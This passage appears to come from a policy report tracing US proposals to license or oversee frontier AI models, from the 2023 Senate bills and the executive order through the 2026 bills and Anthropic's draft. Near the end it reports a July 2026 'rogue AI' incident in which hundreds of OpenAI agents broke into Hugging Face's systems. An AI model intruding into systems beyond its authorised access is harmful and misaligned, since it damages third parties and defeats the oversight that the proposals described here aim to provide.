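OpenAI and Microsoft had not withdrawn their support for licensing before the crisis. This fits the view that the crisis caused the decline. It is a weak point for the view that support was already fading, which predicts that companies would have retreated over the summer and autumn. But OpenAI and Microsoft were one developer and its largest investor, and neither Google nor IBM had ever joined them. If the crisis did reduce industry support for licensing, it could only have done so at these two closely connected companies.

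## What the bills and the executive order did with licensing

Between July and November 2023, senators and the White House wrote four sets of AI rules. A Senate bill in July and the Blumenthal–Hawley framework in September both included licences. President Biden's executive order in October required only reports, and a second Senate bill in November let companies certify themselves. This shift away from licences would be the best evidence that support was fading before the OpenAI board crisis if the same people had written all four, but a different pair of senators led each Senate proposal, and the licence in the July bill had little to do with AI models.

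### The Warren–Graham bill

Elizabeth Warren and Lindsey Graham introduced the *Digital Consumer Protection Commission Act of 2023* (U.S. Senate, 2023) on 27 July, two days after Blumenthal's second AI hearing. The bill would have created a federal commission to regulate online platforms, covering competition, privacy, transparency and national security. The commission would have enforced the law alongside the Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department, according to *Warren, Graham Unveil Bipartisan Bill to Rein in Big Tech* (Office of Senator Warren, 2023). *Senators Propose a Licensing Agency For AI and Other Digital Things* (Lenhart, 2023), by a former House technology adviser, called the bill's licensing part the first outline of the kind of agency that Altman and Marcus had discussed in May.

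The bill, however, would have licensed companies rather than models. The commission would have designated the biggest platforms as "dominant", and a new Office of Licensing for Dominant Platforms would have licensed their operators. The office would have had almost no power to refuse, since under the bill it "shall grant" a licence to every designated operator. The one explicit exception concerned foreign applicants. The office would have had to deny them a licence if the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, a government panel that reviews foreign takeovers, found that the licence would threaten national security.

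Losing its licence was a greater threat to a company, but revocation would have been slow. The office would first petition the commission, and the company would have up to 180 days to reply. The commission would then have up to 180 days to rule. It would consider whether the company had committed repeated, egregious and illegal misconduct that caused significant harm, and whether it had failed to deal with the causes. A revocation would take effect a year after the ruling, or a year after the end of any court challenge, so even without a challenge a company could keep operating for nearly two years after the petition. After that it could not operate in the United States.

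The chief executive, the finance chief and the head of information security would have to certify every year that the company was obeying the rest of the law. Anyone who knowingly made a false certification would face a fine of up to $10 million, up to five years in prison, or both.

The size thresholds in the Senate bill would have limited the scheme to a few companies. A publicly traded company's platform needed at least 50 million monthly US users or 100,000 business users. It also needed either an owner with US sales or a market value above $550 billion, or a billion users worldwide. A private company's platform needed 25 million users or 75,000 business users, plus either an owner with more than $30 billion in assets or earnings, or a billion users worldwide. The commission could raise these numbers but not lower them below the starting values.

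Some AI products might have qualified. Lenhart thought the definition of a platform, which covers services that answer queries from a large volume of information, would probably include generative AI tools. OpenAI might also have qualified through its ties to Microsoft, because the bill counts a right to 25 per cent of a company's profits as control, and press reports in 2023 put Microsoft's share of OpenAI's profits above that. ChatGPT would still have needed enough American users.

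But a licensed company could have released any model it liked. The commission would not have tested models. The closest it could have come to supervising them was to require dominant platforms to file a notice about AI processes they offered to the public, which this report classes as registration. Lenhart was uneasy that the bill regulated companies by size and ignored risk, though she accepted that this kept the burden off new entrants. She was undecided about licensing.

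LegiScan's *Digital Consumer Protection Commission Act of 2023* (2023) lists two sponsors and no action after the bill's referral to the Judiciary Committee. The bill's licences were unusual even among bills for a new regulator. Milken Institute's *Tech Regulation Digest* named them among the features that set it apart from others introduced that summer, such as Bennet and Welch's *Digital Platform Commission Act of 2023* (2023), which had gone to the Senate Commerce Committee in May.

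### The Blumenthal–Hawley framework

Akin Gump's notice of the framework is dated 7 September, but Inside Privacy's *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation* (2023) and WIRED's *Senators Want ChatGPT-Level AI to Require a Government License* (2023) both put the announcement on 8 September. Senator Blumenthal called the framework "the first tough, comprehensive legislative blueprint for real, enforceable AI protections". The version from his office has about 500 words, roughly a quarter of them in the licensing paragraph, while the Warren–Graham bill had 158 pages.

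WIRED understood the proposal as restricting work on models like GPT-4 to companies with licences. On that reading, it was the only one of the four proposals that would have created a full licensing regime.

The senators left several practical questions open, including when a company would need its licence and whether each later model would need a new approval. The rule was to apply to companies "developing" advanced models, which suggests that they would need a licence before training began. But a company can test a model for harm only once the model exists, so the licensing body would presumably have licensed a developer based on its testing programme.

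It also gave no measure of "sophisticated". The Center for AI Policy, which supported the framework, wanted the eventual bill to include specific criteria for which systems needed a licence, and proposed numerical thresholds that the oversight body could adjust as developers got more out of the same computing power.

The senators had thought harder about regulatory capture. They wanted strong conflict-of-interest rules for the body's staff, to limit movement between regulator and industry, and suggested that state attorneys general might share enforcement power. A public database would have let consumers and researchers see which models had caused significant harm. These provisions partly answered Hawley's objection from May, because outsiders could at least have seen harms that the agency missed.

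### The executive order

Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on the *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, on 30 October. He almost certainly could not have required licences for AI models without Congress, so the order relied on powers the government already had. For the most advanced models it used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that, among other things, lets the government demand information from industry.

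The order directed the Commerce Department to require regular reports from companies developing "dual-use foundation models". These were large general-purpose models that could perform well at dangerous tasks, such as evading human control or helping a novice design biological weapons. A company would have to describe its training plans, how it protected the model from theft, and who held the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. It would also have to share the results of its red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model misbehave, and explain what it had done to fix the problems they found.

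Until Commerce wrote a better definition, the duty applied to any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A lower threshold of 10²³ applied to models trained mainly on biological sequences. OpenAI has not published a figure for GPT-4, but outside estimates put it at around 2 × 10²⁵, a fifth of the general threshold. The order also required reports on any computing cluster with a theoretical capacity of 10²⁰ operations per second. At that speed, a cluster could reach the general threshold in about 12 days, although real training runs are much slower.

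Officials would have learned far more from these reports than from a bare registration, which need only show that a model exists. But the order gave Commerce no power to block a model if the test results were alarming. Commerce also had 90 days, until 28 January 2024, to set up the requirement, so no company had to report under it when OpenAI's board dismissed Altman. The order called for a study of open models.

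The president had no obvious way to impose licences, so the order does not prove that the White House had turned against them. His requests to Congress are a little more informative. In the fact sheet accompanying the order, published 18 days before the crisis, the White House called for data privacy legislation but did not mention a licensing law. This suggests that licensing was not one of the administration's priorities, and there is no sign that it had been one in May.

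### The Thune–Klobuchar bill

John Thune and Amy Klobuchar introduced S. 3312 on 15 November, with three sponsors from each party. The bill, as printed in the Congressional Record's *Statements on Introduced Bills and Joint Resolutions* (2023), classifies AI systems by use rather than capability. Most of its duties fall on "deployers", the organisations that use a system, rather than on the company that trained the underlying model.

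"High-impact" systems are those built specifically to make important decisions about a person's access to housing, jobs, credit, education, healthcare or insurance. The deployer must send the Commerce Department a transparency report before using the system and every year after that. The report covers the system's purpose, data and testing, and how the deployer will monitor it. If the deployer fails to send one within 15 days of a warning, Commerce can impose a penalty.

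The bill sets stricter rules for "critical-impact" systems, which make decisions with a legal or similarly significant effect in three areas: the collection of biometric data, such as face scans, without consent; the running of critical infrastructure; and criminal justice. The use must also pose a "significant risk" to constitutional rights or safety, which the bill defines narrowly as a combination of severe, intense, probable and long-lasting risk of harm. The risk of an enormous but unlikely disaster, the kind that worried Bengio and Russell, might not qualify. The duties apply only to non-government organisations, so a police force running its own face-recognition software would be exempt, though a company operating the software for the police might not be.

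An organisation deploying a critical-impact system must assess its risks at least 30 days before making it available to the public. It has 90 days after finishing the assessment to send Commerce a report on it, so an organisation that finishes exactly 30 days before release could send the report 60 days after the public starts using the system. Commerce can ask for more information but may not use either the report or the answers to keep the system off the market, which explicitly rules out a licence.

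Self-certification would have come later. Commerce would have had a year after the law passed to write a plan for testing and certification, with help from an advisory committee of up to 15 people from companies, universities and consumer groups. The bill calls for a three-year plan, but the announcement from Senator Thune's office, *Thune, Klobuchar Lead Commerce Committee Colleagues in Introducing Bipartisan AI Bill* (2023), describes a five-year one. Commerce could issue testing standards only after submitting the plan, and a standard would normally take effect no sooner than 180 days after being issued. If Commerce took the full year, companies would have had no standards in effect to certify against for about 18 months.

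Once a standard applied, the deployer would certify to Commerce that its system met the standard. The government would not have to test the system first. The deployer could not certify if, with reasonable care, it should have known that the certificate was false or misleading. It would also have to report any failure it discovered later, fix the problem, and explain within 10 days what it had done.

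Commerce could fine an organisation up to $300,000 for each violation, or twice the value of the transaction involved if that was higher. It could also prohibit an organisation that had intentionally broken the law from deploying a critical-impact system. This ban may have been easier to impose than it sounds, because Commerce could order an organisation to fix a system that failed a standard, and ignoring the order would be hard to present as an accident. The Attorney General could also ask a federal court to stop violations of the certification rules. But all of these powers depended on somebody having broken a rule, so officials could not use them to withhold a system simply because they were not yet satisfied that it was safe.

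The bill does very little about frontier models specifically. It would have directed NIST to study ways of detecting and understanding anomalous behaviour in AI systems, and required large websites and apps to tell users when they used generative AI. It also mentions a "critical-impact foundation model" without defining the term, which may be left over from an earlier draft that went further or may just be careless drafting.

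### One release under each set of rules

Suppose a private company has trained a chatbot model stronger than GPT-4, using 5 × 10²⁵ operations, and plans to release it next month. The company has 5 million users in the United States, has no parent company, and does not own a giant computing cluster. A bank wants to use the model in a system that decides on loans, and a software firm wants to use it in a product that controls electricity grids. The table assumes that each proposal was fully in force, although none was in 2023.

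| Rules | What the company must do before releasing the chatbot | Can officials stop the release in advance? |
|---|---|---|
| Warren–Graham bill | Follow the bill's privacy rules; no licence, because it is too small | No |
| Blumenthal–Hawley framework | Hold a licence, with programmes for risk management, testing, data and incident reports | Presumably, by refusing the licence |
| Executive order | Nothing, because the model is below 10²⁶ operations | No |
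| Thune–Klobuchar bill | Tell users that AI generates what they see | No |

So under three of the four proposals, a company could have released a model stronger than GPT-4 without the government examining it. The outcome under those three would depend on the company's size, the model's training and its customers, but in no case would the company need a permit for the model.

If Google released the same chatbot, the Warren–Graham bill would apply because of Google's size. Google would already need a licence to run its search engine, whatever it did with AI, and the chatbot would not require another. The commission could at most ask for a notice, but Google would risk losing its licence if it repeatedly broke the law and caused serious harm. The smaller company would not need a licence, although Lenhart pointed out that the bill's privacy section had no size threshold. That section's duty of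 care, a requirement to avoid designs likely to injure users, would therefore apply to a start-up too.

If the company had used four times as much computing power, 2 × 10²⁶ operations, it would have crossed the executive order's reporting threshold and had to report its training, security measures and test results to Commerce. It could still have released the model the next month, even if the tests had gone badly. If a more efficient method had let it reach the same ability with half the computing power, it would not have had to report.

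The Thune–Klobuchar bill mostly regulates the AI developer's customers. A bank would have to file a transparency report before using an AI system for loans. A firm selling AI software for the power grid would have to assess the risks 30 days before launch and, once Commerce had issued a standard, certify that the product met it. The model's developer would have to give both customers the information they needed to comply, including the model's size, an overview of its training data and its known limitations, but not its trade secrets. The software firm might therefore discover a flaw in the model months after millions of people had begun using a chatbot built on it.

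This arrangement would suit anyone who wanted Congress to regulate AI's applications, as Ng did in December. But a chatbot that can help someone make a pathogen can be dangerous even if it isn't used to run something like a power station, and the Thune–Klobuchar bill would not have required any assessment of it.

### The bill Blumenthal hoped for

The framework was meant to be a step toward legislation. Senator Blumenthal told the Connecticut news site CT Insider that he hoped to have a "detailed legislative proposal" ready by the end of 2023, according to Inside Privacy. CSET noted press reports that the framework would be the basis of a bill. Its executive director had told a House committee in June that the country might need an agency to license AI software. The announcement from Blumenthal's office (2023) called licensing and the other principles "a solid starting point", and Blumenthal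 said in it that executives and experts would help shape the legislation.

Neither Blumenthal nor Hawley introduced a bill in 2023 to set up the licensing body. In June, before the framework existed, the two senators had introduced a bill that would let people sue AI companies, which was Hawley's favourite remedy and later became part of the framework.

Neither senator is known to have published a draft or announced another sponsor in the ten weeks before the OpenAI dismissal on 17 November, and neither publicly blamed the dismissal for the delay. The crisis could still explain the delay, since the deadline fell six weeks after the dismissal. The senators may have been drafting steadily until 17 November and then lost their nerve or their allies.

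A more ordinary explanation is that four months was too short. The senators would have had to decide which models needed a licence, when a company had to apply, what it had to prove and who would hear appeals. Warren and Graham had needed 158 pages for a licence that involved no judgement about any model. Schumer's forums also ran until 6 December, and he had said that the committees would use information from them to write bills. Blumenthal had a good reason to wait, and his "hope" had only been a weak commitment.

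### Lost support or a separate preference

The Thune–Klobuchar bill is the strongest evidence for the view that support was already falling. Two days before the crisis, six senators from both parties chose self-certification, and MeriTalk (2023) reported that they argued for it as an improvement on licensing. Three of them were Democrats, whose party was more likely to accept a new regulator. Wicker contrasted the bill's "light-touch framework" with an "overly burdensome and reactive approach", and Thune said he wanted to limit government intervention.

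The timing counts against that reading. Axios (2023) first reported in July that Thune was working on the bill, when trade reporters thought licensing was gaining support and more than five weeks before the Blumenthal–Hawley framework appeared. Thune, a Republican, was working on an alternative within eleven weeks of Altman's testimony, so he seems never to have wanted licences. The mildest Senate bill was under way at about the same time as Warren and Graham's, even though the order in which the four proposals came out suggests a retreat.

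All six sponsors sat on the Commerce Committee, and their bill gave the main work to the Commerce Department, which the committee oversees. Blumenthal and Hawley, who worked from the Judiciary Committee, wanted an independent body. Senators tend to prefer solutions that their own committee can write and supervise, whatever they think of the alternative. This could explain why the two efforts developed separately, without anyone in either group changing sides.

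None of the six had publicly endorsed a frontier licence before November. If any of them had turned against licensing, it was most likely Klobuchar, who had sat through two of Blumenthal's hearings. But her statement on the bill called it "one important step of many necessary", which left room for licences, and she would not have needed to do that if she had decided against them. She could also have supported both the bill and the framework, because the bill regulates uses and the framework regulated models.

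Thune and Klobuchar argued against licences in mid-November, which slightly favours the crisis account, because politicians don't usually bother to distinguish their bill from an idea that everybody has abandoned. But licensing was the best-known proposal for AI that year, so it was an obvious comparison whether or not it had many supporters.

The sponsor lists best fit the view that support for licensing was narrow. During the year, only Warren, Graham, Blumenthal and Hawley put their names to one of the four proposals with a licence in it, and only Blumenthal and Hawley backed a licence for models like GPT-4. None of those four senators was among the six sponsors of the Thune–Klobuchar bill.

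The bill could still have hurt licensing's chances without changing anyone's mind. Schumer had not endorsed any AI bill by 15 November, though Thune's office told Axios that Schumer knew about this one. If he wanted a bipartisan proposal for his package, he could now choose a finished text with six sponsors, while Blumenthal and Hawley had only a paragraph about licences.

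## What happened to licensing after the crisis

On 28 November 2023, eleven days after OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, Senator John Thune gave a floor speech promoting his self-certification bill. If the crisis had made strict AI rules harder to defend, he had good reason to mention it. In the remarks published by his office, he referred to ChatGPT three times but never to the events at OpenAI (Office of Senator John Thune, 2023). He criticized the European Union and President Biden's executive order, which he called "overly broad and heavy-handed". He wanted Congress to regulate AI as lightly as it had the internet, much as he and his co-sponsors had argued before the dismissal.

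Thune did not mention licences either, although two weeks earlier the sponsors had presented their bill as an improvement on licensing. He may have thought licensing was no longer a threat. More likely, he thought an executive order already in force was a better target for a Republican than a licensing proposal in one paragraph of a framework.

None of the four senators who had asked for licences by September 2023 is on record as withdrawing that support over the winter or citing the OpenAI crisis as a reason for doubt. Blumenthal and Hawley missed their end-of-year target for a bill but kept holding hearings on AI. In September 2024 their subcommittee heard testimony from Helen Toner, one of the directors who had dismissed Altman, so they probably did not think the crisis had discredited her.

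Opponents of regulation became better organised that winter. In December 2023 Ben Horowitz, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, wrote that his firm would support any political candidate who opposed regulation that would stifle innovation. This came soon after the crisis, but the firm's views predated it, as his partner Marc Andreessen had published a manifesto against AI regulation in October.

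### Four more senators ask for licences

Five months after the dismissal, four senators who had not signed any of the 2023 licensing proposals made their own. On 16 April 2024, Republicans Mitt Romney of Utah and Jerry Moran of Kansas, Democrat Jack Reed of Rhode Island, and Angus King, a Maine independent who sits with the Democrats, wrote to Schumer and the other three hosts of the Insight Forums. They proposed that the developer of a frontier model should "undergo evaluation and obtain a license" before releasing it (Office of Senator Jack Reed, 2024).

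This was a licensing regime in the strict sense, and in some ways a more complete one than Blumenthal and Hawley's. It would have licensed each model, whereas their framework seemed to license a company for how it managed safety. Developers would have had to notify the oversight body before starting a training run, build in safeguards, and protect the model from theft. Companies that sold or rented out very large amounts of computing power would have had to report it and verify their customers' identities.

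The four senators also answered several objections that critics raised in 2023. Officials could have considered only whether a model had enough safeguards against helping somebody make biological, chemical, cyber or nuclear weapons, so they could not have refused a licence because they disliked a chatbot's politics. Licences would have come in tiers, so a low-risk model could have been licensed for open release, while a riskier one might have been limited to vetted customers. The rules would have covered only models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in Biden's order. Start-ups would not have needed licences, and OpenAI would not have needed one until it built a model much larger than GPT-4.

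That last point made the proposal narrower than Blumenthal and Hawley's and closer to what Altman had asked for in May 2023, but the senators who proposed it had different reasons from his. They cited the Defense Department, the State Department, the intelligence agencies and the director of the FBI on what terrorists or hostile states might do with an advanced model, and hardly discussed AI escaping human control. The OpenAI affair could therefore do little to weaken their argument. Much of their evidence came from before the crisis, including two Senate hearings in September 2023, though they also cited a biosecurity expert's statement to the December forum on risk.

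In *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, published by Senator Jack Reed's office, Romney said the group had spent "the last several months" on the framework. Much of that work probably took place after Altman's dismissal, when senators should have been backing away from licensing if the crisis had weakened support for it. The number of senators who had put their names to a written proposal to license frontier models rose from two before the crisis to six by the end of April 2024.

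Six senators were still far from a majority. The four new ones called their letter an attempt to start a dialogue and asked for comments by 17 May. They left open which body would grant the licences, suggesting the Commerce Department, the Energy Department, a new agency, or a committee of several agencies like the one that reviews foreign takeovers. In June Romney still said he would like to see such a framework adopted, according to Roll Call's *Downplaying AI’s existential risks is a fatal error, some say* (2024).

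### How the licence dropped out of two bills

A second licensing plan surfaced at about the same time. Politico, in a report summarised by the privacy professionals' association IAPP, said that Maria Cantwell, the Washington Democrat who chaired the Commerce Committee, and Todd Young, the Indiana Republican who had co-hosted the forums, planned a bill to license the deployment of "advanced" models. Cantwell's backing would have mattered more than that of almost any other senator, because her committee would normally handle a bill that gave the Commerce Department new powers.

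The bill that Cantwell and Young introduced that month did not include licensing. It would have given the government's AI Safety Institute a legal basis and had it develop voluntary standards and tests. LegiScan's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2024* (2024) records that the Commerce Committee voted to report it on 31 July 2024, the same day as the Thune–Klobuchar bill. Either Cantwell and Young dropped licensing while negotiating the text, or Politico's sources had described a separate plan that never became a bill. If they dropped it, this is the closest thing in the record to a senator abandoning licensing after the crisis. But they would have done so in April, five months after the dismissal, and neither gave OpenAI as a reason.

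Romney's group also softened its proposal, though less. On 19 December 2024 the four senators and Maggie Hassan, a New Hampshire Democrat, introduced the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (U.S. Congress, 2024). The bill dropped the licence requirement. A developer would instead have tested its model with an evaluation designed by a new AI Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department and sent the office the results. The office could then have opened a review of up to 90 days, and could have prohibited the release if it found that the developer had not done enough to reduce chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber risks.

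The two proposals differ in what happens when officials do nothing. Under the April framework, a model without a licence would have stayed off the market. Under the December bill, a company could have released its model unless the office objected, and the office did not have to review every model. The bill did not require companies to wait the full 90 days, although the Commerce Secretary could have set timelines by regulation. It therefore fell short of licensing by the strict definition, but an official could still stop a release because the developer had not shown enough caution, which was the power that made licensing controversial.

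Under the act, anyone who knowingly released a prohibited model could have faced up to 10 years in prison, and a company that broke the rules could have faced fines of up to $1 million a day. A developer could have asked for a second review or appealed to the Commerce Secretary. The sponsors proposed $50 million to run the office, a small budget for an agency that would have had to judge the work of some of the richest companies in the world.

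The senators introduced the bill about two weeks before that Congress ended, so it had no chance of passing. Romney retired from the Senate in January.

### The roadmap and the lobbyists

Schumer's group published its roadmap for AI legislation on 15 May 2024, a month after receiving Romney's letter. The four senators recommended that Congress spend at least $32 billion over three years on AI research and safeguards. They also wanted new testing standards, more transparency about AI products and studies of the effect on jobs. The Associated Press report carried by DRG News (2024) does not list licensing among their recommendations.

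The roadmap would probably have left out licensing in September 2023 as well, because the two Democrats and two Republicans who wrote it included only what all four could accept. Schumer described it as a list of areas with "bipartisan consensus", and he had already said at the first forum that licensing had none. Young told the Associated Press that same week that Congress should not act "more boldly or over-broadly than the circumstances require". A supporter of the crisis account could still point to the omission, since three of the four senators had heard the case for licences at length and the fourth, Schumer, had raised the subject himself with reporters in September.

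Politico instead attributed the mood in Washington that spring to a loosely coordinated lobbying campaign led by IBM and Meta, with support from Nvidia, Andreessen Horowitz, smaller start-ups and the libertarian billionaire Charles Koch. The lobbyists argued that AI was more a business opportunity than a danger to humanity, and that strict safety rules would hand America's lead to China. According to Politico, they had already persuaded key lawmakers to tone down their warnings.

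Politico's two main examples were House members. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, had said in 2023 that advanced AI "freaked" him out and had called for regulation. By spring 2024 he was co-chair of the House's AI task force and wanted to know exactly what threat or harm a law was meant to stop. Jay Obernolte, the California Republican who chaired the task force, said that requiring licences for frontier AI was "the wrong path" and that scepticism about them seemed to be spreading. Politico reported that Obernolte had spent months talking with IBM and its allies.

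This is the best evidence that opinion in Congress shifted against licensing after November 2023. The timing fits the crisis account, but Politico credited the lobbyists with the shift. Obernolte opposed licences, so he had a reason to say that others were coming to agree with him, and he named none of them. Lieu did lose confidence that the danger was clear enough to write a law about, but Politico does not report that he had ever asked for licences.

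Lobbying had grown greatly, but annual counts cannot show whether the OpenAI crisis contributed. The table combines figures from OpenSecrets, which tracks money in politics, with a count by the consumer group Public Citizen.

| Lobbying on AI | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organisations (OpenSecrets) | Fewer than 160 | About 460 | 648 |
| Lobbyists hired, counted once per client (Public Citizen) | 1,552 | 3,410 | No figure |

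The 2022 figure for organisations is derived from *The AI industry uses a light lobbying touch to educate Congress*, an Associated Press report on ABC News that gave a 2023 total of 460, up more than 190 per cent. The 2024 figure comes from TechCrunch's *AI companies upped their federal lobbying spend in 2024 amid regulatory uncertainty*, which gave 458 for 2023. Public Citizen's *Artificial Intelligence Lobbyists Descend on Washington DC* counts a lobbyist with two AI clients twice, so its 3,410 hirings in 2023 represent 2,136 different people.

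The number of organisations lobbying on AI roughly tripled in 2023, the year licensing had its best months, and rose by about 40 per cent in 2024. So the rush to lobby was well under way, or had at least begun, before the crisis. Most of these organisations probably had no position on licensing, since the totals include hospitals, banks and defence firms with an interest in any AI rule.

Lobbyists told the Associated Press that they mainly wanted to convince Congress that fears about AI were overblown and that it should not copy the EU. Max Tegmark, whose institute had endorsed licences, compared the academics' position to explaining something to a person in the front row of a heavy metal concert. Craig Albright, chief lobbyist for a software trade group whose members included OpenAI, Microsoft and IBM, said they were "pushing on an open door". His remark fits the view that support for licensing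 was always thin, since his members would have needed to push harder if Congress had been close to passing strict rules.

### The companies change course in 2025

The two companies that had supported licensing in 2023 did not renounce it in the weeks after Altman's return. The New York Times' *Emboldened by Trump, A.I. Companies Lobby for Fewer Rules* dates the clearest change to Donald Trump's election in November 2024, a year after the crisis. Technology leaders had spent about two years asking Washington to regulate them, but early in Trump's second term, Meta, Google, OpenAI and others asked his administration to block state AI laws and to declare that they could legally train models on copyrighted work. They also wanted tax breaks, federal data and easier access to energy.

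Altman proposed a licensing agency in 2023 and rejected prior approval at a Senate hearing in May 2025, which fits this chronology. By the second date, the president wanted American dominance in AI, the companies had seen the EU's rules take shape, and no senator who controlled the Senate's schedule was asking for licences. An executive who only wanted to please whoever was in power would have taken much the same positions in both years.

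The crisis could also have weakened support for licensing more slowly, by removing Toner and McCauley from OpenAI's board. They might have objected when Altman abandoned his licensing proposal. But there is no public evidence that either had pressed him to make it, and he had begun to describe his threshold for licensing in vaguer and more distant terms while they were still on the board.

The industry's political spending kept rising. Lobbying on AI reached a record $130 million in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *The Web of Tech Power Fighting to Shape the Future* (2026). Sludge's *AI Boom on K Street* (2026) reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had provided a large share of the $125 million held by Leading the Future, a campaign fund. The fund's affiliates opposed candidates such as Alex Bores, a New York assemblyman who had co-sponsored a state AI safety bill. Meta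 put $65 million into other funds, and Anthropic put in $20 million.

### Blumenthal and Hawley after 2023

Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, who had proposed the best-known licensing framework in 2023, introduced a bill in September 2025 that kept compulsory oversight of frontier models but left out the licence. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act would set up a federal testing programme in the Energy Department. A developer could not deploy an advanced system unless it took part and gave officials the information they requested. This is stricter than registration but weaker than the 2023 framework, because a developer that cooperates can release its model even if the tests go badly.

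The two senators have not given the OpenAI board crisis as the reason. The more obvious one is that their own party leaders had changed position, with a president who opposed most AI regulation and a Republican majority in the Senate. In September 2026 the senators were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026).

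Hawley has moved furthest back towards the lawsuits he preferred in May 2023. At a hearing on 30 September 2026 he said AI companies should pay for the harm their products cause, like any other manufacturer. MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules* quotes his answer to executives who wanted to help write the rules: "No to them writing the regulations." *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026), published the next day, describes a bill by Hawley and the Connecticut Democrat Chris Murphy that would make developers and operators of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking incidents.

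A later event at OpenAI prompted that hearing. In July 2026, hundreds of the company's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. At the hearing, Blumenthal also dismissed the White House's new safety agreement with the leading companies, which the president had called "morally binding". He objected that a company could simply stop being morally bound (Krishnan 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident*). He had said nearly the same about the voluntary promises of July 2023.

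### Proposals in Congress in 2026

By the autumn of 2026, lawmakers were again discussing whether the government should be able to stop a dangerous model, but most of their proposals gave officials that power without requiring a licence.

Politico had cited two of the lawmakers behind these proposals as evidence of a cooler mood in 2024. Lieu now sponsors a bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). He said it was needed to prevent "catastrophic harm", so he now seems to see the kind of threat he had been asking about.

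Obernolte's more elaborate bill, U.S. Congress' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would license auditors rather than AI developers. He introduced it on 23 July 2026 with the Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan and two further members from each party, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Representative Jay Obernolte, 2026). Developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire an independent auditor to assess how they manage catastrophic risk. The auditor would report at least every six months. The Commerce Department would license auditors and could revoke a licence, for example if an auditor lost its independence from the industry.

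Developers themselves would only have to register. A company with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending would have to file a statement and pay a fee before it could develop, deploy or operate a frontier model. The statement would cover the company's name, addresses, owners and contacts, but not the model's safety. A company that failed to file would face a $10,000 daily penalty, which is trivial for a business of that size.

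Obernolte still opposes licensing frontier developers, but he has accepted much of what licensing was meant to achieve. His test for an acceptable risk, that a model's benefits should outweigh its dangers, is close to the safety case that Marcus wanted the government to review in 2023. Under the FRONTIER Act, a private auditor would apply this test, and the government would step in only when the danger became urgent. According to the bill-tracking service BillTrack50, the Commerce Secretary could order a company to suspend a model posing an imminent catastrophic risk, and the act would override some state laws. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) lists the bill as pending in committee.

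The Senate has moved in the same direction. Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, reported on 10 September that senators from both parties might soon introduce a safety bill. Four days later Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, described a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models. Thune, now majority leader, has drafted what may be the same bill, which covers catastrophic risks. He worked on it with Klobuchar and Cruz, even though Cruz had opposed prior approval throughout 2023. Gold (2026), in *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more*, reported on a separate bill that would have the Federal Trade Commission enforce disclosure rules.

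OpenAI is also asking for regulation again, though not for licences. In September 2026 its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, called for "mandatory, capability-based national regulation". Its proposals include testing standards, independent assessments, cybersecurity protections and incident reporting, according to Business Standard's *US senators call for AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings* (2026).

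Anthropic's proposal would leave officials with the least discretion. In October the company confirmed that it was circulating a draft bill under which the government could block a model only if it posed an imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. Even then, the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge to block the model, and no other agency could suspend one, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports*. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* reports that the government had already used export controls in June to cut off access to two of Anthropic's models for nearly three weeks. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER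 Act, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*.

The table shows how the main proposals since the crisis compare.

| Proposal | Date | Does a developer need a permit? | Who could stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Romney, Reed, Moran and King's framework | April 2024 | Yes, for each frontier model | The oversight body, by refusing a licence |
| The same senators' bill, with Hassan | December 2024 | No | The Commerce Department, after a review |
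| Hawley and Blumenthal's testing bill | September 2025 | No, but it must take part in testing | Nobody, if the developer takes part |
| FRONTIER Act | July 2026 | No, but it must register | The Commerce Secretary, in an emergency |
| Anthropic's draft | October 2026 | No | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request |

The strictest proposal now before Congress, a bill that Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont announced in September 2026, goes beyond licensing. It would ban "superintelligent AI" and pause the development of advanced AI until a federal regulator had written safety rules, according to Boston 25 News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup*. Those rules would determine whether companies then needed permits. Outside Congress, the campaign group ControlAI still proposes a three-tier licensing system run by a new regulator, with licences covering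 development as well as release, as Blumenthal and Hawley's appeared to in 2023.
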